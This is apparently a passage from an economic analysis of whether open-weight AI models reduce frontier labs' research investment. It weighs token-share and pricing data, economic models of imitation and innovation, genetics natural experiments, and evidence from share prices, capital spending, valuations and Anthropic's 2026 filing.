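The change extends beyond OpenRouter. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a similar service for directing requests to different models. Open-weight models reached 56 percent of tokens there in August, according to Kitson (2026), *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. In a survey by the research firm IDC, 47 percent of decision-makers at American companies with more than a thousand employees said they used a Chinese model for at least one purpose, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Trade-Down*. Only one in five said they used one heavily, so the shift among large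 companies was probably smaller than the token counts suggest. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measures of adoption "incredibly imprecise", partly because he has not seen the big cloud companies break down usage by type of model.

Cost seems to have driven much of the shift. Augusto Marietti, whose company Kong sells software for managing such traffic, told Axios that customers found the flagship models too expensive. Agents had increased their bills. According to Zhang and colleagues, the average request from a coding agent on OpenRouter grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, which nearly triples its cost if the price per token stays the same. Companies responded by using cheap models for routine coding and summaries and premium models for the hardest problems.

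Token shares exaggerate how much revenue the closed labs lost. In 2025, open models had about a fifth of the tokens but 4 percent of the revenue. SnipVote puts their average price in November 2026 at a quarter of closed models'. If the same ratio held for the tokens customers bought, open models' 71.7 percent of tokens would amount to about 39 percent of spending. If closed models' tokens cost ten times as much, as they might when so much of the volume goes to the cheapest models, open models' share of spending would be about 20 percent. Either share would be several times that of 2025, but closed models would still earn most of the money.

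The market was also growing so quickly that a smaller share could mean larger sales. OpenRouter handled an average of just under 5 trillion tokens a week in the second half of 2025 and 164 trillion a week in October 2026, by Zhang and colleagues' count. Even with their share falling from 73 to 28 percent, closed models' volume would have grown about thirteenfold. Some of the work that went to open models might not have been worth doing at closed models' prices, in which case the labs didn't lose that business. The labs' company-wide revenue, discussed below with their investment, is a better measure of how they fared.

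Average prices also fell, but an average can fall without any lab cutting its prices if buyers move to cheaper open models. Kitson reports a 23.2 percent drop in the average price per token on Vercel's service, and Asplund reports that OpenRouter's own revenue per token fell by about 60 percent. Suppose closed models cost six times as much as open ones, and the closed models' share of tokens falls from 80 to 28 percent. The average price then drops by about half, even if no seller changes its prices.

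### Scarce computing and price caps

Thompson argued in Stratechery that a shortage of computing keeps closed models' prices high even though cheap open models are widely available. In his view, the same shortage makes Chinese models look cheap. He called the result a "price umbrella" because the labs' high prices leave room for other sellers to charge less.

In Thompson's example, a chip shortage limits three suppliers to 20 units in total, when buyers want 25 at a price of $20. The price rises above $20 until demand falls to 20 units, and even the supplier with the highest costs makes a profit. No supplier gains by undercutting the others, because each already sells everything it can make. Thompson observed that profits of this kind had spread along the supply chain. SpaceXAI bought chips from Nvidia and rented computing to Anthropic at a high margin, which Anthropic could afford because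 its own customers paid even more.

On this account, closed models' prices will fall once enough data centers open, whether or not anyone publishes weights. Thompson expected the leading labs' low costs to let them cope with this and to make them hard to beat in the market for less advanced models. By the time a capability is no longer at the frontier, the lab that reached it first has had some months to make it cheaper to serve.

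The industry analyst Nick Patience argued in *Edition 15* of his newsletter (2026) that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price." A customer that could switch to an open model has bargaining power even if it stays with its current provider, so a low market share for open models doesn't prove that they have little effect.

In an invented example, a company could run its work on a hosted open model for $20,000 a month. Switching would cost $300,000, or $25,000 a month spread over a year, and the company expects the weaker model's mistakes to cost another $30,000 a month. It will stay with its closed model as long as that costs less than $75,000 a month. If a better open model reduces the expected cost of mistakes to $10,000, the limit drops to $55,000. A lab that was charging $70,000 then has to cut its price or lose the customer. If it cuts the price, usage data will show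 no movement toward open models.

The example also shows how a cap could coexist with the large price differences that Nagle and Yue found. The closed model can cost more than three times as much as the open one before the customer switches, because most of the limit comes from the cost of switching and the risk of worse results. Nagle and Yue thought that open models "likely" held closed prices down, but didn't test it. Tools that choose a model for each request make switching cheaper and should lower the cap. Patience notes that in October 2026 Microsoft released a small model that makes this choice, and that Google's new agent chooses between Gemini and Claude.

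There is little direct evidence of a cap so far. Closed labs made few price cuts after DeepSeek's releases in early 2025, which counts against a strong cap, though open models were less of a threat then. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models in OpenRouter's catalog, found that closed models' median list price was 5.6 times that of open ones, with no measurable change in the gap since 2023. But it compared prices per token without adjusting for capability, and a cap could affect what labs charge for new models. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol after Kimi K3 went on sale for less. A cap could explain that cut, but so could competition from other closed labs or an increase in OpenAI's computing capacity.

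Open models can still cap a lab's prices during a computing shortage, but the cap is higher because hosts of open models need the same chips as the labs. In the example, if a shortage raises the hosted model's price from $20,000 to $40,000 a month, the most the lab can charge rises from $75,000 to $95,000. When chips become plentiful, hosts can lower their prices, which lowers the cap. Prices from 2025 and 2026 may therefore understate how much open models will reduce closed labs' margins once the shortage ends. Thompson expects the labs to make up the difference in volume, but that would depend on how much more customers buy at the lower price and how much of it they buy from the labs.

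## When easier copying lowers research spending and when it raises it

The argument's fourth premise, that labs and investors who expect to earn less from the next model will spend less on developing it, does not always hold. A lab deciding whether to develop a model compares what it would earn with that model to what it would earn without it, and copying can lower both amounts. If copying mostly reduces what the lab would earn without the new model, the lab has more reason to invest, even though it is poorer overall. Economic models differ on whether easier copying raises or lowers research spending because they make different assumptions about what rivals copy, how soon, and whether rivals do any research themselves.

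### Arrow on captured value and secure monopolies

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow treated an invention as information, which is expensive to discover and cheap to pass on. This makes it hard to sell, because any buyer can reproduce it and compete with the seller. Buyers also can't tell what it is worth until they see it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Patents help only partly, since using an invention reveals some of it and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Research is also risky, and insurance against failure would weaken a company's efforts to succeed. Arrow concluded that private companies invest too little in research, especially basic research, whose results are mainly useful for further research.

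A closed lab avoids part of this problem by selling answers instead of weights. Customers can test the model before committing, and they never hold a file they could resell. But Arrow pointed out that once information exists, society gets the most from it if everyone can use it for no more than the cost of passing it on, so the restrictions that help a lab earn back its research spending also limit the use of the results.

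Arrow argued separately, leaving out copying, that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units of a product at a price of p dollars. Each unit costs $60 to make, and an invention would cut that to $40. A monopolist charges $80 before the invention and earns $400. Afterwards it charges $70 and earns $900, so the invention is worth $500 to it. In a competitive industry, the price is $60 and customers buy 40 units. An outside inventor can charge producers a royalty of $20 per unit and earn $800. The monopolist gains less because its new profit partly replaces the $400 it already earned, which economists call the replacement effect. Both inventors receive less than the invention could be worth to society, since buyers would gain $1,000 if the product sold at its new cost of $40.

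Arrow's result depends on the monopoly being secure, because he assumed that only the monopolist could invent anything. He considered a temporary monopoly, which newcomers can end with their own inventions, closer to competition. Frontier AI is closer to that case. On OpenRouter, the median frontier model lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks, mostly to other developers' newer models. A leading lab that stopped doing research would not keep its profits for long, so it has a reason to continue even without competition from open-weight models.

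### Copying the current model and copying the next one

The replacement effect still explains why it matters which model rivals copy. The lab in the worked example earns a margin of $400 million a month until an equivalent model appears, and $100 million a month afterward. Suppose the lab can either keep selling its current model for another year or spend $3 billion on a better one. The better model would earn $500 million a month if rivals had nothing as good as the current one. These numbers are all invented.

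| What rivals publish | Monthly margin without the new model | Monthly margin with it | Gain over 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $400 million | $500 million | $1.2 billion |
| An equivalent of the current model | $100 million | $400 million | $3.6 billion |
| The same, plus an equivalent of the new model after month 4 | $100 million | $400 million, then $100 million | $1.2 billion |
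| Equivalents of both models at once | $100 million | $100 million | None |

The project pays only if rivals have already copied the current model and will take a long time to copy the next one. The lab needs ten months as the only seller of the next model to recover its $3 billion. It needed six in the original example, where it would have earned nothing without the project. Here it would still earn $100 million a month.

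In practice the same follower usually copies both models, so its lag determines whether copying encourages or discourages research. With these numbers, a follower that always takes eleven months gives the lab a reason to develop the next model, while one that always takes four months makes that model a bad investment. A lab that publishes its own weights at launch is in the last row, because hosts can sell everything it can.

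### Matched rivals and laggards

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) uses the same comparison of profits before and after an invention. In its model, each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart, and a laggard has to draw level before it can take the lead. Tougher competition lowers the profits of level firms, so each has more to gain by pulling ahead, which Aghion and colleagues call the escape-competition effect. But tougher competition gives a laggard less to gain from catching up, because it would then be in a price war with an equal.

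Overall innovation depends on how often the firms in an industry are level and how often one leads. When competition is weak, level firms earn comfortable profits and have little reason to innovate, so industries spend most of their time level, and more competition increases innovation. When competition is already fierce, one firm quickly gets ahead and industries spend most of their time with a leader and a discouraged laggard, so still more competition slows innovation. A graph of innovation against competition is therefore shaped like an upside-down U for some settings of the model, though for others it only rises or only falls.

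Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 British firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it. They measured competition by the industry's average profit margin after the cost of capital, treating a lower margin as a sign of more competition. Innovation was highest where that margin was about 5 percent. Because innovation can itself change how competitive an industry is, they also looked at changes in competition that came from government policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatizations and the European single market, and found the same shape.

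They also tried research spending in place of patents. The curve looked similar but was not statistically significant, partly because British companies did not have to report research spending before 1990. The evidence for the inverted U is therefore weakest for research spending, the subject of the fourth premise. AI labs are also hard to place on the curve, because the British measure uses operating profit, which companies normally calculate after paying for research, while a lab's margin on its models still has to cover research.

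Some of the economic model's assumptions fit frontier AI well. In early 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta released closed models with nearly equal scores, which is close to the "level" case in the economic model. Competition should push labs in that position to invest, but discourage a company further back from doing so. For instance, a closed developer that spent a year matching Kimi K3 would be selling something that customers can already rent from a dozen hosts.

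The model fits hosts least well. Both firms in the model do research, and a firm that pulls ahead always keeps its lead for a while. A host that downloads weights does no research, and if the weights are released on launch day, the developer never gets the lead that the escape-competition effect depends on.

### A little copying and a lot of copying

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models how the ease of copying affects economic growth. In the model, a follower can catch up through its own research, but it also has some chance of catching up by copying, without doing research. A little of this copying almost always speeds up growth, but a great deal always slows it, and growth approaches zero as copying becomes ever easier.

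The article on British industries solves a simple version of this model, in which a leader can't extend its lead beyond one step. Let a leader earn 0.5 a year, a laggard nothing, and each of two level firms 0.1. A firm that wants breakthroughs at an average rate of n a year must spend n²/2 on research. If followers copy for free at an average rate of h a year, and firms ignore interest, then the rates they choose are

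level firm: n = √(h² + 0.8) − h

laggard: m = √(h² + 1 + n²) − h − n

The firms are level for a fraction (m + h) / (2n + m + h) of the time. A laggard's breakthrough only brings it level with the leader, so the frontier advances only when the firms are already level, at a rate of 2n. Without free copying (h = 0), n is 0.89 and m is 0.45, so the firms are level 20 percent of the time and the frontier advances 0.36 times a year.

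| Average wait for a free copy | Time the firms are level | Frontier advances per decade | Research spending (no copying = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forever | 20% | 3.6 | 100 |
| 2 years | 40% | 4.2 | 52 |
| 1 year | 62% | 4.2 | 31 |
| 6 months | 84% | 3.2 | 13 |
| 3 months | 95% | 1.9 | 4 |

As copying gets easier, research spending falls throughout the table, but progress speeds up at first. Part of the lost spending is the laggard's, which only repeated the leader's work. Level firms also spend less each, but they are level more often, so two firms are advancing the frontier for more of the time. Once copying is fast enough, each firm does so little research that progress slows as well.

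In this example, the fourth premise holds for spending at every speed of copying, but lower spending doesn't necessarily mean slower progress. Tougher price competition raises research spending. If the wait for a free copy stays at two years, spending rises by about half as competition between equally advanced firms goes from its weakest to its strongest. A published model can bring both changes, because it helps followers catch up and puts more sellers of similar products on the market, so its net effect on spending could go either way.

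The years in the table are arbitrary, so the bottom row can't be used to draw conclusions about Kimi's three-month lag. Leaders in this simple version also stop doing research until somebody catches up, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI. In the fuller version, leaders keep doing research and their leads can grow without limit. Progress still rises and then falls as copying gets easier, except in some cases where competition is already close to its maximum.

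### Imitators that invent

Some imitators add something of their own. *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2009) studies industries where each invention builds on the one before, as Microsoft's Excel built on Lotus 1-2-3 and Lotus built on VisiCalc. In the paper's model, firms take different approaches to the same goal, so two firms are more likely to reach it than one. An inventor that lets a rival copy its product gives up some current profit but makes a next invention more likely, and it can copy that invention if the rival makes it.

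Suppose each invention is worth v, a firm working alone has a probability p of making the next one, and the sequence ends if nobody does. Leaving out research costs, the firm's expected earnings are W = p(v + W), so W = pv/(1 − p). Now suppose a rival copies each invention and also works on the next. At least one of the two firms succeeds with probability P, and each keeps a share s of the value. The original firm then expects to earn sPv/(1 − P).

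Let v be $1 billion and p be 50 percent. If the two firms' chances are independent, P is 75 percent.

| Situation | Expected earnings from one invention | Expected earnings from the whole sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm works alone | $500 million | $1 billion |
| A rival copies, does research and takes half | $375 million | $1.5 billion |
| A rival copies, does no research and takes half | $250 million | $500 million |

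The firm loses by being copied on a single invention, but it gains $500 million over the whole sequence, provided the rival does research. It would still gain if it kept more than a third of each invention's value. With an equal split, the firm gains from being copied whenever P is greater than 2p/(1 + p), which is the condition Bessen and Maskin give. Their example is Apple, which led the personal computer market in 1981 and ran full-page advertisements beginning "Welcome, IBM. Seriously." when IBM entered it.

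The bottom row describes a host that takes half of the business and contributes nothing to the next model, so the original firm loses half of its earnings. Bessen and Maskin said that their result doesn't cover such cases. They assume that imitators make differentiated products rather than knockoffs, and that entry takes money or time. They wrote that inventors would need some form of protection if copying were instant and entry were free.

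Published research on model design fits Bessen and Maskin's assumptions better than published weights do, since a lab that borrows a design still has to train its own model. Cursor's Composer models fall in between, because Cursor started with Moonshot's weights but added a great deal of training. In Bessen and Maskin's model, Cursor's work would benefit Moonshot only if Moonshot could use the improvements in its next model. Cursor sells Composer as its own product, so Moonshot will learn only a limited amount from it.

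The share s that a developer keeps after its model is copied depends on what else it controls. In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj predicted that patents and secrecy would not keep rivals out of generative AI for long, but that control of computing power, private data and user feedback would. A developer with those assets can still earn money from a model that others have copied. Moonshot's progress since 2024 counts against the prediction that incumbents would keep newcomers from building competitive models. The companies best placed to host a copied model, such as Amazon, already own the computing power to do so.

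A lab could also keep its weights private and license them to rivals with good ideas, but Bessen and Maskin explained why this often fails. The owner doesn't know how much a particular rival's research costs, so it may set a fee that rivals with low costs will pay but that drives away others whose work would have been worth having.

As evidence, they pointed to American court decisions in the 1980s and 1990s that strengthened software patents. The companies that obtained most of those patents, largely makers of computers and electronics, then reduced their research spending relative to sales. This fits the theory and, unlike much of the evidence on copying, is about spending. But it is only suggestive, because the ratio also falls if sales grow faster than research spending.

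### Two natural experiments

Biology offers better evidence on the effects of making research material easier or harder to use. From 1999 to 2001, the private company Celera sequenced human genes in competition with the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which released its data for free. Celera charged substantial fees for its data and required a license for any commercial product based on it. These restrictions ended for each gene when the public project sequenced it, which it had done for all of them by 2003.

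Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had held with others that became known in the same year. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 publications on each of Celera's genes and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3 percent of Celera's genes and 5.4 percent of the others.

Celera's genes might have been less interesting to begin with, so Williams tested whether research on a gene increased once Celera lost control of it, and whether genes that Celera held longer had less follow-on work than those it held briefly. Across these tests, Celera's control reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent, and the effect lasted well after the control ended.

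DuPont held rights over certain genetically engineered mice, and in the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements that made it easier for academics to use them. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) tracked later research that built on papers describing engineered mice, and compared the change for mice covered by the agreements with the change for other engineered mice. According to Williams, who cites an earlier version of the study, citations to papers on the covered mice rose by 20 to 40 percent relative to the rest. More new researchers entered the field, and they explored a wider range of questions.

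Both studies measure follow-on work, meaning what other people did with something that already existed. They support the claim that publishing a model helps others build on it. Neither measures how much the original developer invested, which is what the fourth premise concerns. Williams says the prospect of owning the data may have drawn Celera into sequencing in the first place. After Celera announced its plans in 1998, the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003. Celera's control over its data held back later research, but it may also have led to the sequences being produced sooner.

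*Of Mice and Academics* is a little more relevant to the premise, because it also found that easier access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. But the agreements that eased access concerned academics, and those who create mice probably depend more on grants and reputation than on sales. An AI lab that funds its next model from revenue might react quite differently.

The size of the follow-on effect also seems to depend on the kind of control. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that patents had, on average, no important effect on later research, possibly because anyone can read a patented sequence. Celera, by contrast, controlled its data through contracts. Weights on a private server are more like Celera's data, since outsiders can use them only on the owner's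 terms.

### A race in which only the lead counts

The models so far describe how copying affects research. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, instead studied when an AI developer in a race would choose to open its model. The developers could be companies or countries, and each has a starting position, meaning the progress it will make on its own. A developer that opens its model gains benefits from outside contributors, such as bug fixes, improvements and a reputation that helps it recruit. Its rivals also gain, because they can learn from the model and build on it, and some may gain more than others.

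A developer's final position is its starting position, plus its gain from opening if it opens, plus whatever it picks up from others that open. Its payoff is

payoff = own position − position of its best rival

Mladenovic and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all setting, though a developer that comes second still prefers to lose by less. Progress that helps a developer and its best rival equally is worth nothing to either.

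An outcome is an equilibrium if no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. Opening is therefore worthwhile when a developer's own gain is larger than the resulting rise in its best rival's position. (Two of the paper's corollaries print the rival's gain the wrong way round, but its definitions and its main result lead to this condition.)

In this example, a leading lab starts at 100 and a follower starts at 80. If the leader releases its model openly, the leader gains 5 and the follower gains 12. If the follower does, the follower gains 6 and the leader gains 2. The table shows the leader's final lead, which the leader wants to be large and the follower wants to be small.

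| | Follower stays closed | Follower opens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader stays closed | 20 | 16 |
| Leader opens | 13 | 9 |

The leader is better off closed and the follower is better off open, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore a closed leader and an open follower, which resembles the split between a leader such as Anthropic or OpenAI and a follower such as Moonshot.

In a two-player race, though, the starting positions don't affect the choice. If the follower were at 100 and the leader at 80, and the gains were the same, each would choose as before. The follower opens its model because doing so helps it more than it helps its rival. Mladenovic and colleagues think this is usually true of developers that are far behind, since a leader has little to learn from them. That assumption about the gains is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the two-player model.

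Starting positions matter with three or more labs, because a lab can then help a rival without helping its best rival. Suppose two labs are at 100 and 90 and a third is at 70. If the third lab releases its model openly, it gains 4, the lab at 100 gains 1 and the lab at 90 gains 8. The third lab's gap to the leader shrinks from 30 to 27, so its payoff improves by 3, even though the lab at 90 gained twice as much as it did.

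If the middle lab starts at 97 instead of 90, the third lab's opening would lift it to 105. The top position would rise by 5, and the third lab would rather stay closed. Mladenovic and colleagues also allow developers to open partially, for example by publishing weights without the training data, and assume that all gains shrink in proportion. The third lab's best choice is then to open by three sevenths, or about 43 percent. This is the point where the middle lab catches up with the leader, and opening further would raise the top position faster than the third lab's own. With partial opening, at least one equilibrium always exists. When developers can only open fully or not at all, checking whether any equilibrium has a developer opening can become extremely slow as the number of developers grows.

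The model describes frontier AI only if developers care about nothing but their lead. Several labs earn billions of dollars from models, and customers often use more than one, so the market has not been winner-takes-all so far. A company might still behave as if it were, if it believed that whichever lab automates AI research first will stay ahead permanently. The payoff also leaves out money, so it can't represent a chipmaker or a cloud company that publishes models to sell something else.

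The most important limit for the fourth premise is that each developer's own progress is fixed. Under this assumption, opening can only raise total progress, because no developer responds by doing less research. In the two-lab example, the total is 180 if both labs stay closed, 188 in equilibrium and 205 if both open.

Suppose the payoff stayed the same but labs could choose how much research to do. An extra point of progress would add one point to a closed lab's payoff whatever its rivals had published, so a rival's release would not change its incentive to do research. The publisher's incentive would fall if releasing a better model helped its rivals more. If its best rival gained 0.4 points from every point the publisher added, each point would increase the publisher's lead by only 0.6.

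## Investment before and after major open releases

In theory, easier copying can raise or lower research spending, so the fourth premise needs evidence from the industry. Technology shares fell sharply after two open-weight releases, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Spending on AI kept growing after R1, and the evidence so far shows no cutback after K3. But demand for AI was also growing very quickly, so rising totals can't show how much more labs might have spent without these releases.

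### Share prices

DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025. Share prices fell sharply a week later, on January 27, when Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, or nearly $600 billion, and the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell about 3 percent. KRDO, an American broadcaster, noted in its coverage of K3 that US stocks recovered quickly and technology companies kept spending on AI infrastructure.

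Moonshot unveiled K3 on Thursday, July 16, 2026, and markets fell around the world the next day. The figures below come from Fortune (2026), NBC Palm Springs (2026) and OPB's *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (2026).

| Company or index | Description | Change on July 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | Large US companies | −1% |
| Nasdaq Composite | US index, mostly technology | −1.4% |
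| Nvidia | Designs AI chips | −2.8% |
| Taipei index | Taiwanese companies | −6.5% |
| TSMC | Manufactures AI chips | −7.3% |
| Tokyo index | Japanese companies | −4% |
| SoftBank | Large investor in OpenAI | −9% |
| Z.ai | Publishes open-weight models | almost −30% |

SoftBank fell about 5 points more than the Tokyo market, and Nvidia fell about 2 points more than the S&P 500. Subtracting the home market's change is a common way to isolate the effect of news about one company. SoftBank's share price is the closest proxy in the table for the value of a closed lab, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares. Z.ai fell the most, although it releases its own models openly. Investors apparently expected K3 to take business from other open-weight developers as well as from closed labs.

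Other news affected prices that week. Chip shares had been dropping since late June, and Alphabet had lost 4 percent on Thursday after reports that it was delaying its flagship AI model. South Korea's main index had fallen 6.4 percent on one day that week and 8.9 percent on another before the market closed for a holiday on Friday.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the share price falls to the release of the weights. R1's weights had been public for a week before shares fell in January, and K3's weights were not yet available when shares fell in July. Fortune reported that investors saw K3 as a challenge to the belief that American companies could stay ahead simply by outspending Chinese ones on computing. A closed model of the same quality would have raised the same doubt.

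Chip shares are a poor measure of research incentives because Nvidia sells to companies that host models as well as to labs. Morningstar's *Kimi 3.0 Might Be a DeepSeek Moment* called the fall in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft shares misplaced and left its estimates of their value unchanged. It argued that companies would still need cloud computing to run open-weight models even if those models equaled the best American ones, and that cheaper answers would increase demand for it. That is a reason to expect more data centers, but not more research by the labs that lose customers.

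### Capital expenditure plans

The largest technology companies did not cut their spending plans after R1. Microsoft had announced in early January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in the fiscal year ending that June. On January 24, after R1's release but before the market fell, Meta set its capital expenditure for 2025 at $60 billion to $65 billion. In the first week of February, Alphabet announced plans to spend about $75 billion, up from $52.5 billion in 2024, and Amazon announced plans to spend about $100 billion.

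Zhang and colleagues cite plans by the four largest American cloud providers to spend a total of about $325 billion in 2025, and forecasts of more than $500 billion for 2026. By the time K3 appeared, large cloud companies were on course to spend around $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to The Next Web. The two sources may not cover exactly the same companies, but spending probably about doubled in the year after R1.

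The totals after R1 therefore neither support nor refute Ball's claim that open-weight models deter capital expenditure. Data centers take a long time to plan and build, so companies had decided on much of their 2025 spending before R1. The $700 billion estimate dates from K3's launch, so it can't show whether K3 changed anyone's plans. These figures also don't measure investment in research, because companies that host models need data centers too.

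### Funding and valuations

Valuations more directly affect what labs can spend on research. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. At the end of March 2025, about ten weeks after R1's release, it announced a round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion that same month at $61.5 billion, more than three times its valuation a year earlier. Investors were willing to pay much more for both companies than before, whatever they thought R1 would do to future margins.

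Valuations had risen much further by the time K3 was released. Your AI Reference (2026) puts OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion after it raised $122 billion in March 2026. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the spring, and O'Brien (2026) reported its valuation as $965 billion.

After K3, investors' expectations for Anthropic fell somewhat but stayed well above its spring valuation of $965 billion. In late October, some were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion for its stock market listing, down from the $2 trillion they had discussed earlier, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing (Parekh, 2026). To raise $65 billion, Anthropic would have to sell 6.7 percent of the company at a valuation of $965 billion, 4.3 percent at $1.5 trillion, and 3.3 percent at $2 trillion. The lower expectations would make raising money more expensive than Anthropic might have hoped,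 but still much cheaper than in the spring.

The decline also had explanations other than open models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes it mainly to Anthropic's models losing ground in practice, partly to OpenAI's closed model, Astra. It also mentions users' dislike of several Opus models, concerns about how Fable retains data, and claims that business slows in the summer. Parekh expected OpenAI to list its shares in 2027, so OpenAI had no market price to compare.

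### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic applied to list its shares on October 26, 2026, and added its third-quarter results to the application on November 2. The company took in $4.6 billion in 2025, up from $386 million the year before and only $41 million in 2023. The quarterly figures in the table show how quickly revenue overtook computing costs. The computing costs for the first two quarters are based on Parekh's figure for computing cost per dollar of revenue.

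| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Expense per dollar of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to March 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.51 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.5 billion | $0.48 |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

K3 came out at the start of the last quarter in the table. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in that quarter, after 144 percent in the previous one, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Neither has an obvious connection to K3.

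The computing expense covers serving customers as well as research, so we can't tell from its growth how research spending changed. For illustration, if serving cost 30 cents per dollar of revenue in both 2026 quarters, about $2.1 billion would be left for other computing in the second quarter and $4.8 billion in the third. But if the expensive short-term chips raised serving costs to 45 cents in the third quarter, only $2.2 billion would be left. The same total could therefore mean that research computing more than doubled or that it hardly changed.

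Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* compares the company's compute spending of $433 million in all of 2023 with nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's computing expense has been tripling each year. Research computing very probably grew at both companies, but these totals don't show by how much.

### Price cuts in the third quarter

The filing also includes a figure more directly relevant to the margin, "a decrease of approximately $600 million" in revenue between the second and third quarters (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The decrease came from contractual discounts and lower prices on new models. Nolan suggested that competitors' price cuts may have contributed.

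Anthropic's revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, or 47 percent. If customers had used the models just as much without the $600 million reduction, it would have risen by $6 billion, or 52 percent. The reduction had a proportionally larger effect on profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which leaves out stock-based pay and the donation charges, was about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 15 percent. An extra $600 million would have raised that profit by almost a quarter.

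That is an upper limit on what the lower prices cost, since some customers presumably used the models more because they were cheaper. Open-weight rivals also don't account for all of it. OpenAI was competing for Anthropic's customers too, and a lab may charge less for a new model because it costs less to serve. Still, the figure shows how a company's sales can grow rapidly while lower prices reduce the money available for research.

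### Anthropic's cash and commitments

Anthropic does not depend on this year's margin to fund its research. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its operations also brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, according to Parekh. By the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line, which is enough to pay for 3.7 years of computing at the third quarter's rate even if it sold nothing.

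Anthropic therefore has enough cash to protect its research for some time if profits fall. A lower valuation would matter more because the company has agreed to buy so much computing. By early November, its purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Its commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings.

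Rijo says these commitments run over the next two decades. Spread evenly over 20 years, they would average about $45 billion a year, not far above the third quarter's annual rate of just under $40 billion. The payments are probably concentrated in the earlier years, since the total includes about $161 billion of five-year leases on Google-designed chips. Anthropic will have to pay for most of this computing from later sales or by raising more money.

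A company that expected open models to destroy its margins would have little reason to sign such contracts, so the commitments are evidence against the idea that K3 ended the incentive to invest. But a lab that expected slower progress in its models could still need large amounts of computing power to serve a growing number of customers.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it did not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates and could not promise that it would "continue to grow at all," as quoted in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Its policy statements address open models more specifically. In Anthropic's position on open weights, Amodei agreed that they strengthen competition "at least for some use cases." According to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*, he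 also argued that industrial-scale distillation lets rivals approach the leading labs with much less investment in computing. He made these points while proposing new government policies and did not estimate the value of the business Anthropic has lost.

### Why rising spending doesn't refute the premise

The fourth premise compares what labs spend when others publish strong models with what they would have spent at the same time if nobody had. Researchers can observe only the first amount, and last year's spending is a poor substitute for the second because the market for AI has also changed since then.

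Suppose a lab expects a margin of $10 billion and spends 60 percent of it, or $6 billion, on research. Over the next year, demand quadruples, which would raise the margin to $40 billion, but open-weight rivals reduce it by a quarter to $30 billion. The lab still spends 60 percent on research, which is now $18 billion. That is triple its earlier budget but $6 billion less than the $24 billion it would have spent without the open models. These numbers are invented, but research spending can rise even as open models hold it back whenever demand grows faster than rivals reduce the margin.

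In general, if demand multiplies the lab's margin by g and open models take a fraction d of the result, research spending changes by a factor of

g × (1 − d)

Spending falls only if d, the share of the margin lost to open models, is greater than 1 − 1/g, where g is the factor by which demand grows. If demand grows fourfold, open models could take up to 75 percent of the margin without reducing spending below its old level. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times as high as a year earlier. If demand grew that much, even a 90 percent loss of margin would leave spending higher than before. At the latest quarter's growth of 47 percent, a loss of about a third would stop the increase. Slower growth would therefore make any harm from open models easier to see.

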